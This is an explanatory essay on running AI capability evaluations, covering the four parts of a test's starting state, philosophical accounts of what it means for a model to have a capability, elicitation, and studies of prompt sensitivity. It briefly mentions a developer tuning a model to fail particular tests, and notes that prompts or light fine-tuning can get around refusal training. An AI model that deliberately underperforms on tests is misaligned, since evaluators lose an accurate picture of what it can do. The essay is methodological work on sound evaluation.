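# Controlling the starting context and state of AI capability evaluations

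## What a model starts a test with

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers all run such tests, and the public usually sees the result as a single percentage next to the model's name. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, when the software around it carried forward only the notes that the model chose to keep. The same model at the same effort setting scored 98.6% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark.

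The model's name was the same both times. What differed was the material it had to work with at each step.

### The model and what it reads

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for computing with them. During training, the developer runs the model on a huge body of text, and later on examples and exercises of the behaviour it wants, adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve the output. The developer normally freezes the weights after training, so taking a test doesn't change them, and nothing the model works out during the test is stored in them.

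The model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text: a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark. The guide site AI Toolbox puts recent models from the developer Anthropic at roughly 0.555 words per token. Given a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₜ, the weights w determine a probability for every possible next token:

p_w(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation. The calculation uses only the weights and the sequence so far, so anything that influences the next token must be in one of them.

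The sequence has a maximum length. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. It compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the text used in training. Anthropic's newer models have windows of a million tokens, about 555,000 words at the rate above, and its older ones have windows of 200,000 tokens. The context is whatever text and other input the window holds at a given moment.

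Several kinds of material share that space. The system prompt comes first and gives standing instructions ("you are a careful programmer; never delete files"). The user prompt contains the request. A tester may put worked examples between the two, which are problems of the same type with their solutions. These don't change the model's weights, but they give it a pattern to continue. Documents, images and descriptions of any tools the model may use also take up space.

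Many current models also write out reasoning, usually hidden from the customer, before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, these reasoning tokens occupy the context window even though customers cannot see them, and a single problem may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. If they use up the whole token allowance, the response stops as incomplete, possibly before the model has produced any visible text. A tester who doesn't check for this will record a missing answer as a wrong one.

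### Tools, harness and memory

A model on its own only produces tokens. To open a file or run a program, it writes a request in an agreed format, and software called the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context. The harness also supplies the prompt and determines what the model keeps from one step to the next. An agent is a model that works in such a loop, using tools over many steps towards a goal. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. It distinguishes this agent harness, also called a scaffold, from the evaluation harness, which launches the tests and collects the grades. From here on, "harness" alone means the agent harness.

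Some harnesses also maintain a memory store, which is information saved outside the weights and fed back to the model in later steps or sessions. It can be as simple as a text file of notes. The store can affect the model only if the harness copies some of its contents into the context or provides a tool for looking them up.

A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a definition of success, and a benchmark is a collection of tasks with a common scoring method. A trial is one attempt by a model at one task. The grader that scores the trial can be a program, another model working from a rubric, or a person. The transcript is the full log of the trial, including every output, tool call and tool result. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a travel agent program's transcript may end with a message that it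 has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

Terminology is not settled. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, calls a task a "test item" and warns that some people use "benchmark" for what it calls an evaluation. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for such testing as only beginning to emerge.

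### Four parts of the starting state

The starting state is everything in place when a trial begins. It has four parts, and they differ a good deal in who controls them.

| Part | Who sets it | Who can see it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, through training | Only the developer, unless it publishes them | Until the developer changes or withdraws the model |
| Context | The tester and the harness, plus any text the service adds | The model, and the tester apart from hidden material | At most one trial or conversation; the harness may drop parts sooner |
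| Memory | Earlier steps and sessions; the tester can fill or empty it | Anyone with access to the store; the model sees what the harness passes on | Until someone deletes it |
| Environment | The tester, who builds the machine that the model works in | The tester; the model sees what its tools return | Until a reset, which returns it to a known state |

A model's name does not fully specify its weights. Different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A developer may also have several versions under one name. When METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided both the final version and one that METR calls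 "railfree", presumably a version without some of the usual safeguards. A model may also become unavailable. OpenAI retired code-davinci-002 in January 2024, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this made at least hundreds of studies impossible to reproduce.

The tester writes most of the context, but the service that runs the model can add to it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's service inserts a line into the system prompt stating how many tokens the model has in total, and after each tool call it adds an update on how many remain. Anthropic documents these additions, and they are harmless enough, but they show that the prompt a tester saves may differ from the one the model received.

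OpenAI lets customers pass a model's earlier reasoning back to it in encrypted form, so a tester can store this part of the context and supply it at the next step but can read only a summary of it. METR got access to the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, which ordinary testers don't have, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. However, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

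Unlike context, memory persists after a trial ends. Testers who build the harness can start with an empty store, but those who use a finished chat product have less control. As Biderman and colleagues observe, such products may have features like personalisation, and it takes some care to establish what the product has retained from earlier use.

The environment is the computer the agent acts on, including its files, installed programs, network connection, and limits on time and processing power. Testers usually make it a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine, so that the agent's actions cannot affect anything outside it. The environment is the only one of the four parts that the agent changes as it works.

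### The expected score

A compact notation helps to keep the parts separate. Write w for the weights, c for the starting context, m for the memory and e for the environment. Then

S(w, c, m, e) = the expected score of a trial that starts from w, c, m and e.

"Expected" here means the average over a very large number of trials that all have the same start. Trials differ because software picks each token partly at random. Testers can set a parameter called temperature to zero so that the software always picks the most likely token, but the Network notes that results still vary somewhat, for reasons such as the way a provider processes several customers' requests together.

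On a pass/fail task, S is the probability of a pass. A tester estimates it by running n trials and taking the fraction that succeed. The standard error of this estimate is √(S(1 − S)/n). An agent with S = 0.75 has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of passing three trials in a row, so a tester who runs only three could easily miss that it fails a quarter of the time. With 100 trials, the standard error is about four percentage points. These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is one reason Anthropic wants each trial to start from a clean environment.

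The harness has no letter of its own. It writes most of c and loads m, and its fixed rules (which tools exist, what to discard when the context window fills up) fit best under e, along with settings such as the amount of reasoning allowed. The task and the grader also need no letter, because they stay the same throughout a comparison. In this notation, the two Astra results are estimates of S for the same w under two different versions of e. The contexts also came to differ, but only after play began, because the rules differed.

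### One coding task from start to grade

In an example task from Anthropic, an agent must fix a login system that accepts empty passwords. Suppose a tester runs the task with a small memory store attached.

Before the model produces anything, the evaluation harness starts a fresh container, e, with the project's source code, its existing tests and the programs needed to run them. The memory store, m, contains one line from an earlier session: the login code is in a folder called src/auth. The harness then assembles the opening text, c, from a system prompt, descriptions of three tools (read a file, edit a file, run the tests), the description of the fault and the line from memory. The starting state is complete once the harness has sent this text to a server that holds the weights, w. The server treats all of the text as one long sequence of tokens.

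The first tokens are probably hidden reasoning. A request to read a file in src/auth follows. Without the line from memory, the agent might have spent its first few steps searching for the right folder, so m has already had an effect, but only through a sentence in the context. The harness opens the file inside the container and appends its text to the sequence, so e has now entered through the context too.

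Next the model writes a correction and sends it to the harness to save. Saving it changes the container from its starting condition. The model then sends a command to run the tests, the container runs them, and the results go into the context. If the tester forgot to install a library that the login code needs, the tests will fail even if the correction is right, and the model may then change code that needed no repair. The loop continues until the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit on steps or tokens.

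After the agent finishes, two automatic tests check that the system rejects an empty password and a missing one. Another check looks in the security log for an entry showing a blocked login. Anthropic's example also includes programs that scan the code for errors, a second model that grades the code's quality against a rubric, and a check that the agent used the expected tools. Anthropic listed all of these to show the range, and says that the tests plus a quality rubric are typically enough in practice. If the agent's closing message says it has fixed the fault, that doesn't affect the automatic tests, because they examine the code in the container.

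Only the weights and the context affected the model directly. Memory and the environment affected it by changing what the context later contained. The environment also affected the grade, because the graders ran their checks inside it. A tester who saved only the opening prompt and the final grade would therefore have lost most of what the model read.

If the agent fails, the cause may be the weights, a confusing prompt, a misleading note in the memory store or the missing library, and the grade is the same in each case. Experiments that vary one part at a time can measure how much S changes when c, m or e changes and w stays fixed. To run them, a tester must be able to record all four parts and restore them for the next trial. How closely anyone can do this is an open question, because some reasoning is encrypted and some models are withdrawn from service. Outsiders would also like to use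 the scores to infer what the training contained and what it changed, since they mostly cannot inspect the training itself. But a score depends on all four parts, and training directly accounts for only w.

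## Having a capability and showing it under given conditions

A test score describes how a model performed from one starting state. People usually care about claims that don't mention that state, such as that a model can write working malware or can't yet design a drug. To infer such a claim from a score, an evaluator needs some account of what it means for a model to be able to do something.

On the simplest account, a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue that most people in machine learning assume something like this, and that it isn't enough. One of their examples is BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its score came from rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that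 shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples for which those rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

### Succeeding when it "tries"

Harding and Sharadin base their alternative on the old idea that a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. On their definition, a model is able to do X if and only if, under at least one set of background conditions, its outputs reliably succeed at X across a range of questions when the best explanation of those outputs is that they were directed at X.

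"Trying" is their shorthand for the if-clause and doesn't imply that the model has a will. They propose a behavioural test for it. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and stays the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt had told the model to answer 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be correct, but it would stay at 57 when 23 became 24, so the model wouldn't be trying to add. An attempt can also fail, as when a model tries to add but consistently gives sums that are ten too high.

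Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the task, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. A behavioural test also can't distinguish between two processes that always behave identically. Telling them apart would require examining the computation inside the model.

The word "reliably" excludes success by luck, since a program that picks every token at random could, very rarely, print a correct proof. Harding and Sharadin don't specify how often a model must succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability if the model's probability of success is above a threshold δ, which separates a stable ability from lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) relies instead on a stable pattern over groups of similar test items, since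 a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer.

The background conditions are everything outside the model, which Harding and Sharadin define narrowly as the weights and the structure of the calculation. The prompt, the rule for picking tokens and any filters are all conditions, so they fall under c, m and e in S(w, c, m, e). To apply the definition, an evaluator runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and checks whether the rest reliably succeed under any one set. If only five outputs in a hundred remain, five successes are weak evidence about the other ninety-five questions, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution in such cases.

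### Masks, phobias and sprinters

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a conditional analysis of ability in 1912, but most philosophers had given up on the idea by the early 1970s, according to *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023). *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) reviews the standard counterexamples, several of which have close counterparts in model testing.

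A gymnast on a shaky boat still has the general ability to do a handstand, although she would fall if she tried one there. Philosophers call this a masked ability. A content filter that blocks every harmful output would mask a model's abilities in the same way. Harding and Sharadin's definition covers masked abilities because it requires only that the model show the ability under some set of conditions, such as with the filter off. But an outside tester who can reach the model only through the filter cannot turn it off.

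Another kind of case is a mimic, in which something behaves as if it had a disposition it lacks. A concrete block wired to an explosive would break if someone struck it, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a prompt that contains the answer can let a model answer correctly without having the capability being tested. In a third kind of case, a fink, the attempt to trigger a disposition changes it. For example, a safety device might cut the current in a live wire the moment anyone touches it. A service that passed dangerous requests to a weaker model would be a fink, since making the request would swap w for other weights.

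The hardest counterexamples are cases where the attempt never happens. In a case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, Larry has a pathological aversion to red sweets and cannot bring himself to try to take one. He would succeed if he tried, so the conditional is true, yet it seems wrong to say that he can take one. A model trained to refuse harmful requests is a similar case. Harding and Sharadin think that such training usually makes attempts rarer without removing the capability, because a little further training undoes the refusals and suitable prompts get around them. But they concede that if the model refused without exception, it would be natural to say it had lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried.

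They mention a repair, which adds that some suitable attempt must be practically available to the model. Kittle objects to the version of this repair for people because saying which attempts are available to someone already says what that person can do, so the conditional adds nothing. Harding and Sharadin have a partial answer for language models, where availability can be the probability that the model produces an attempt. An evaluator can measure this probability, although it depends on the prompt.

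Vetter and Jaster also doubt that every ability requires reliability. Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, though he almost always fails when he tries. How reliable a model needs to be depends on how valuable a success is and how easily someone can recognise one. Anthropic uses the measure pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which for independent attempts is 1 − (1 − S)ᵏ. With S = 0.02 and 50 attempts, pass@k is 64%. That is enough for an attacker who can quickly check whether a program breaks into a computer, but a program that answers a bank's customers needs to be far more reliable.

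### Four readings of "can do X"

Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same tasks under three prompts. Model A scores 40, 55 and 70. Model B scores 54, 56 and 58. Which model is better at the tasks depends on what it means to say that a model "can do" them.

| Reading | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under one fixed condition | S with one named prompt, here the first | 40 | 54 |
| On average over conditions | The mean of S over the three prompts | 55 | 56 |
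| Under the best permitted condition | The highest S among the three | 70 | 58 |
| Under conditions of actual use | The mean of S, weighted by how often each prompt occurs in use, here 20%, 20% and 60% | 61 | 56.8 |

A fixed condition is easy to state and repeat, but the choice of prompt can change whether A or B leads. B leads by 14 points with the first prompt, and A leads by 12 with the third. The average also depends on which three prompts were chosen, and adding a fourth that suited A slightly better than B could erase B's one-point lead.

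Harding and Sharadin's definition is closest to the best permitted condition, and they recommend finding the best condition for each model separately. In an example from Kittle that helps show why, Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Both have the ability, but no single condition would show it in both. Whether rival models should still share a harness is disputed. Which conditions are permitted matters, because a prompt that contains the answers would give any model a high score.

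The best score is also biased upward. If three prompts were equally good, with a true score of 55, and the evaluator ran each on 100 independent tasks, the highest of the three results would average about 59. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

For someone deciding whether to buy the model, the most relevant weights are those that match actual use. A company that writes one prompt for all its customers gives that prompt a weight of 100%, and if it picks the third prompt, A leads 70 to 58. An evaluator worried about misuse has more reason to look at the condition where the model scores highest, since a determined attacker will search for it.

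### From a score to a conclusion

The inference from failure to inability goes like this:

1. Over enough trials, the model failed at X from the starting state (c, m, e).
2. A model that could do X would have succeeded from that state.
3. So the model cannot do X.

The inference from success to ability has the same form:

1. Over enough trials, the model succeeded at X from the starting state (c, m, e).
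2. A model that could not do X would have failed from that state.
3. So the model can do X.

Both arguments are valid, but the second premise of each may be false. In the argument from failure, it is false if the prompt was confusing, a library was missing, the token allowance ran out or the grader rejected correct answers. In the argument from success, it is false if the answer was in the prompt, the memory store or a file the model could open. It is also false if the model had memorised the answer in training, and controlling c, m and e does not help with this because the answer is in w. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding that GPT-4 had memorised most of a well-known set of questions about cause and effect.

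The starting state affects how much an evaluator can learn from a test result. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator initially thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't do X. In a badly prepared starting state, a capable model would pass 40% of the time and an incapable one never would, so a single failure lowers the probability that the model is capable only from 50% to 37.5%. In a state that reveals the answer, a capable model would pass 95% of the time and an incapable one 90%, so a single pass raises that probability only from 50% to about 51%.

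Conditions that strengthen one of the two arguments can also weaken the other. When an evaluator adds hints and worked examples, a capable model becomes more likely to succeed, so a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. But an incapable model also becomes more likely to succeed, so a success is weaker evidence that the model has it.

### Supplied steps, extra training and CORE-Bench

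A model may fail a question unaided but answer it correctly when the prompt contains part of the solution. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that take images and video as well as text. They broke each task into steps and asked each question in three ways: unaided, with correct answers to the earlier steps in the prompt, and with wrong ones. On the questions they class as cognitive, the average score rose from 0.41 unaided to 0.72 with the correct answers. Many of the unaided failures therefore came from earlier steps and didn't show that the models lacked the skill being tested. The 0.72 shows that the models could often do the last part of a task, but not that they could do all of it.

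Wrong answers to the earlier steps also raised the cognitive scores of 10 of the 12 models. Supplied text can evidently help even when it is wrong, perhaps because it shows which steps to take. An evaluator who wants to know what a hint contributed therefore needs to test a false hint too.

A prompt that explains a general method, such as long multiplication, gives the model less help than a prompt that contains the answer. If the model then multiplies new pairs of numbers correctly, it passes Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, and the evaluator can conclude that it can multiply when told how. The result is no evidence that the model could have worked out the method itself.

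Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, changes the model's weights. A test after fine-tuning therefore measures S(w′, c, m, e), and Harding and Sharadin hold that w′ is strictly a different model. They still allow that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence about w. This holds only if so little training couldn't have created the ability. Failure after fine-tuning can be stronger evidence of inability than failure before it, as long as the training was competent and didn't damage something else the task needs.

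Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. One of the company's researchers then looked into the failures and found faults in the evaluation. The grader had marked 96.12 wrong because the reference answer was 96.124991…. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made the exact result impossible to reproduce. After Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less constrained harness, the model scored 95%.

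Reading the 42% as the limit of the model's ability relies on a false second premise, because a perfectly capable agent would also have failed some of those tasks. But the tasks and the grader changed along with e, so the two scores are not values of the same S. Anthropic doesn't say how many points came from each change. Most of the rise could come from better grading, in which case the model had been succeeding all along, or from the harness, in which case the model succeeded only once it had more freedom to work.

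The 95% figure deserves some scrutiny, because a developer has more reason to look for faults that lower its model's score than for faults that raise it. Still, faults that lower scores do seem to be common. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails all 100 trials of a task, the task is usually broken. It also describes tasks in METR's benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grader required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions lost marks.

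### Elicitation

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance. Its purpose is to ensure that a model with the capability would succeed, so that failure is evidence that the model lacks it.

Guidelines from 2024 for testing autonomous agents set out an early procedure. The evaluator first makes sure the model can follow instructions and use tools, and gives it a command line, room to reason and some way of handling long histories. The evaluator then runs the model on practice tasks, which are separate from the test tasks, and sorts its failures by how easily someone could fix them.

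Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. For example, the harness may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may refuse the task or submit its answer unchecked with most of its tokens unused. The evaluator fixes these failures even when they appear in the final test, and may count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to reduce them on the development tasks but does not correct them in the final test. Other failures fall between these two types because fixing them helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step, for instance, may avoid mistakes on a short task but run out of tokens on a long one.

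The guidelines called for this effort because someone who steals a model, or a customer with a clever prompt, may get more out of it than a casual tester does. A developer could even have tuned a model to fail the particular tests. The guidelines acknowledged that their recommendations were informed guesses that nobody had yet tried in a full evaluation. They also left the evaluator a good deal of discretion, which is presumably why they asked for a written explanation of every failure, so that a third party could check it.

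Anthropic's current advice shares some of this. Anthropic recommends that evaluators read transcripts, check whether each failure seems fair, and write a reference solution to prove that the task is solvable. But it also recommends that the agent work roughly the same way in the test as in the product, so the score measures performance in actual use rather than under the best permitted conditions. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol leaned further towards the best conditions, since METR had unusual access to the model that could help it distinguish spurious failures from real ones.

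### Where eliciting ends and teaching begins

If an evaluator helps a model enough, the help creates the ability that the test was supposed to find. There are several ways to distinguish help that reveals an ability from help that creates it.

One way to distinguish teaching a model a capability from eliciting one it already has is to count any intervention that changes the weights w as teaching and everything else as eliciting. This boundary is sharp, anyone with access to the weights can check it, and it fits Harding and Sharadin's view that a fine-tuned model is a new model. However, it gives some odd results. Giving the model a prompt that contains a complete solution would count as eliciting, and a few training steps that only stop the model from refusing would count as teaching.

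Harding and Sharadin propose measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by the computing power needed for fine-tuning. If a few minutes of fine-tuning produce a skill in a model that took months to train, most of what the skill requires was probably there already. This is also roughly the computing power an attacker would need to elicit the capability. But a small amount of training can still insert a specific fact, and if that fact is the answer to the test question, the result doesn't show that the model already had the capability. There is also no obvious threshold between a little training and a lot.

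The 2024 guidelines suggest a boundary based on generality. Telling an agent today's date or how its tools work helps on almost any task without giving away the answer to any of them. A hint that helps on only one task may well contain part of its solution. This rule works well for prompts but less well for training, because a long course in mathematics would help on many tasks and would plainly be teaching.

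A fourth boundary is based on how often the model succeeds before it gets any help. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* distinguishes tasks on which a model's chance of success is effectively zero from those it solves reliably, with an unstable region between them. On this view, raising the chance from 2% to 80% could count as eliciting an ability, while raising it from zero would be teaching. The advantage of this boundary is that it depends directly on whether the model already had the ability. But zero is hard to establish in practice. After 100 failures in 100 independent trials, the true success rate could still be about 3%. And on a multiple-choice question with four options, a model without the ability would still succeed a quarter of the time by guessing.

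Where to draw the line between eliciting a capability and teaching it depends on the purpose of the test. Someone worried about stolen weights has little need for the line, because a thief can prompt, fine-tune and build tools whether or not these count as teaching. It is more useful to measure what a thief could achieve with each level of effort. Someone who wants to know what the developer's training put into the model does need the line, because otherwise that training would be credited with skills that the evaluator's own prompts or fine-tuning supplied. A cautious evaluator would therefore report the score before and after each kind of help.

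## How the opening text changes the score

A change to the prompt can affect a model's score even when it gives the model no help with the task. Some changes are as small as a colon or a line break. Others assign the model a role or let it infer that it is being tested.

### Layout and wording

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues tested several open-source models on prompts that differed only in small details of layout, such as capital letters, spaces and separators. On some tasks, the best layout scored as much as 76 points higher than the worst, according to *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). A layout's score on one model also did little to predict its score on another, so testers couldn't solve the problem by agreeing on one layout.

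In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested the plausible idea that larger models, trained on more varied text, would overcome this sensitivity. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. Some alterations damaged the words, with typos, extra spaces or missing small words like "of". Others put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the question, added material such as a persona, or replaced the question with a paraphrase by GPT-4o. GPT-5 examined 2,400 of the questions with damaged words to check that they could still be answered, and flagged only five as having lost something essential.

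The table gives average accuracy in per cent for five of the eight models, with no worked examples in the prompt. For groups with several alterations, it gives the figure for the most harmful one.

| Model | Original | Damaged words | Padding | Persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 72.2 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 73.2 | 70.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 76.1 | 81.2 | 81.0 |
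| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 59.8 | 65.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.1 | 21.9 | 28.7 | 45.3 |

Putting quotation marks around the questions caused the largest fall, about 21 points, which halved the score of Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model. The two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, lost 6 and 9 points when typos were added to the questions. That test is severe, though, because its default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, which is far worse than most people's typing.

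Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its losses might be smaller when it reasons at length. They also tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning, under three kinds of word damage. Reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but protected it very little from the damage, which lowered its score by 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 without.

A single alteration also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) in 63% of cases. Even a swap between two close rivals counts as a change, so this figure makes the effect look larger than it is. Romanou and colleagues compare rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With six models, one swap of neighbours lowers it to 0.94. Most alterations gave averages between 0.82 and 0.91, which corresponds to two or three such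 swaps. Quotation marks and line breaks gave lower averages, between 0.63 and 0.67.

### Testing with many prompts

If no single prompt is the right one, a tester can estimate how the score varies over many of them. Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, has five steps:

1. Collect a pool of templates, say 100, that put the same questions in different forms.
2. Pick a small sample of template–question pairs, in which each template and each question comes up about equally often, and run the model on those pairs only.
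3. Fit a statistical model to the results, which gives each template i a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ.
4. Use the fitted values to fill in the pairs that the model never answered, and average over questions to get a score for each template.
5. Sort the 100 scores and report their mean and quantiles.

The simplest version of the statistical model comes from educational testing, where θ stands for a pupil's ability:

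P(correct answer to question j with template i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

For a question with β = −0.5, a template with θ = 0.5 gives a 73% chance of a correct answer, and one with θ = −0.5 gives 50%. The method needs few answers because each one gives information about both a template and a question. Running all of MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with 100 templates would take 1.4 million answers. Polo and colleagues get accurate estimates with only as many answers as it takes to run two to four templates.

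They read the 5% quantile as the score a user unskilled at writing prompts might get, the median as typical performance, and the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve. The 95% quantile is close to defining capability as performance under the best permitted conditions, but it takes more data to estimate than the median because it lies near the extreme of the distribution. The simple formula also assumes that a good template helps on every question, which can't be quite right if some layouts help on one question and hurt on another.

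When Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates, overall scores across the 57 subjects varied relatively little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, scores with the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points. Gains and losses presumably cancel out over many subjects, so a model's total score on a broad benchmark is safer to quote than its score in one subject, such as college chemistry.

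*DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, tested combinations of prompt features on a much larger scale. It varied the labels, separators and order of the answer options, the wording of the instructions, and whether the prompt contained worked examples, which gives 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 versions of each question. The public dataset has 250 million answers, all from small open models. When results were averaged over the other features, the wording of the instructions alone moved the accuracy of Mistral's 7B model by 8 points.

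The most extreme result in *DOVE* is that the model OLMo scored from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text. One of the six orderings of the answer options puts the correct one first in every question. OLMo probably always picked the first option, which would make nearly all its answers right with that ordering and could make nearly all of them wrong with another. A tester who leaves that ordering out of the pool of prompts gets a much narrower distribution for the same model, so a report of quantiles should include the pool.

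Habba and colleagues also compared ways of finding a good prompt from a limited number of model answers. Choosing the best value of each feature separately worked better than taking the single highest-scoring prompt, a method that became reliable only after tens of millions of answers. This is probably because the highest observed score tends to be inflated by chance, while the average for a feature value such as Roman numerals draws on thousands of prompts.

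### Questions, prompts and chance

Romanou and colleagues divide the total variance of a model's answers in such an experiment among three sources. Some questions are harder than others, some prompts work better than others for a given question, and the model may answer the same text differently on a second run.

In an invented example, a model answers four questions under two prompts. The table shows how often it is right over a very large number of runs.

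| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Question 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Question 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A right-or-wrong result that averages 0.5 has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The part due to questions is the variance of the four averages in the last column, 0.145. Each prompt's score differs from the question's average by 0.2 on questions 2 and 3 and equals it on questions 1 and 4, so the part due to prompts is (0.04 + 0.04)/4 = 0.02. The part due to chance is the mean of p(1 − p) over the eight combinations, 0.085. Questions therefore account for 58% of the total variance, prompts for 8% and chance for 34%.

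A tester who ran each combination only once could not separate the effect of prompts from chance, and the two together account for 42% of the variance. Romanou and colleagues ran each combination once, so they call their figures for prompts an upper bound. They attribute to prompts about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

The share of variance due to prompts also doesn't measure the gap in scores between them. In the example, prompts account for only 8% of the variance, but the two scores are 20 points apart. Conversely, prompts can account for all of the variance without changing the score. If a model always got the first of two questions right and the second wrong with prompt A, and the reverse with prompt B, it would score 50% with both. This is how prompts can explain a quarter of the variance in Claude Opus 4.5's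 answers while most alterations move its average by only a point or two.

On MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Romanou and colleagues attribute over half of the variance to the alterations. They suggest that models now have much the same knowledge of the material in these benchmarks, so they differ mainly in robustness. For GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation. If a model can't work out the answer, an extra space may be enough to change which option it picks. Habba and colleagues found that a model answered some questions correctly in every version and others incorrectly in every version, which fits the idea that the sensitivity is concentrated on questions where the model's confidence is low.

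### Rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way testers score answers. A common method for multiple-choice questions takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as the next piece of text, without having the model write an answer. If a new layout makes the model more likely to begin with "The answer is", the probabilities of the options may no longer reflect its choice. Hua and colleagues cite a case in which changing the labels from "A:" to "(1)" completely reversed the ranking of four models.

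One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. Most benchmarks were scored twice, first by the usual rules and then by a second model that was given the correct answer and judged whether the response meant the same thing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, using the judge reduced the standard deviation of Gemma 2's score across templates from 28 points to half a point. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge made little difference on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the scoring rules already recognised equivalent expressions.

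The newer data support this objection for rewording. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases lowered scores by little more than a point at most for seven of the eight models, all but GPT-5. But Hua and colleagues didn't test typos or damaged spacing, which caused most of the drop in the commercial models' scores.

*Brittlebench* also scores answers rigidly. The models could reason freely but had to put the final letter inside a tag, and software read only the tag. When the questions were in quotation marks and the prompt included worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Guessing would have given roughly 20 to 25%, so the model must often have failed to produce an answer that the software could read. The headline fall of 21 points, for the same model and the same quotation marks, therefore probably includes many such failures. I am less confident that this explains the commercial models' losses,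 because the instruction about the tag was in a system prompt that the typos didn't alter.

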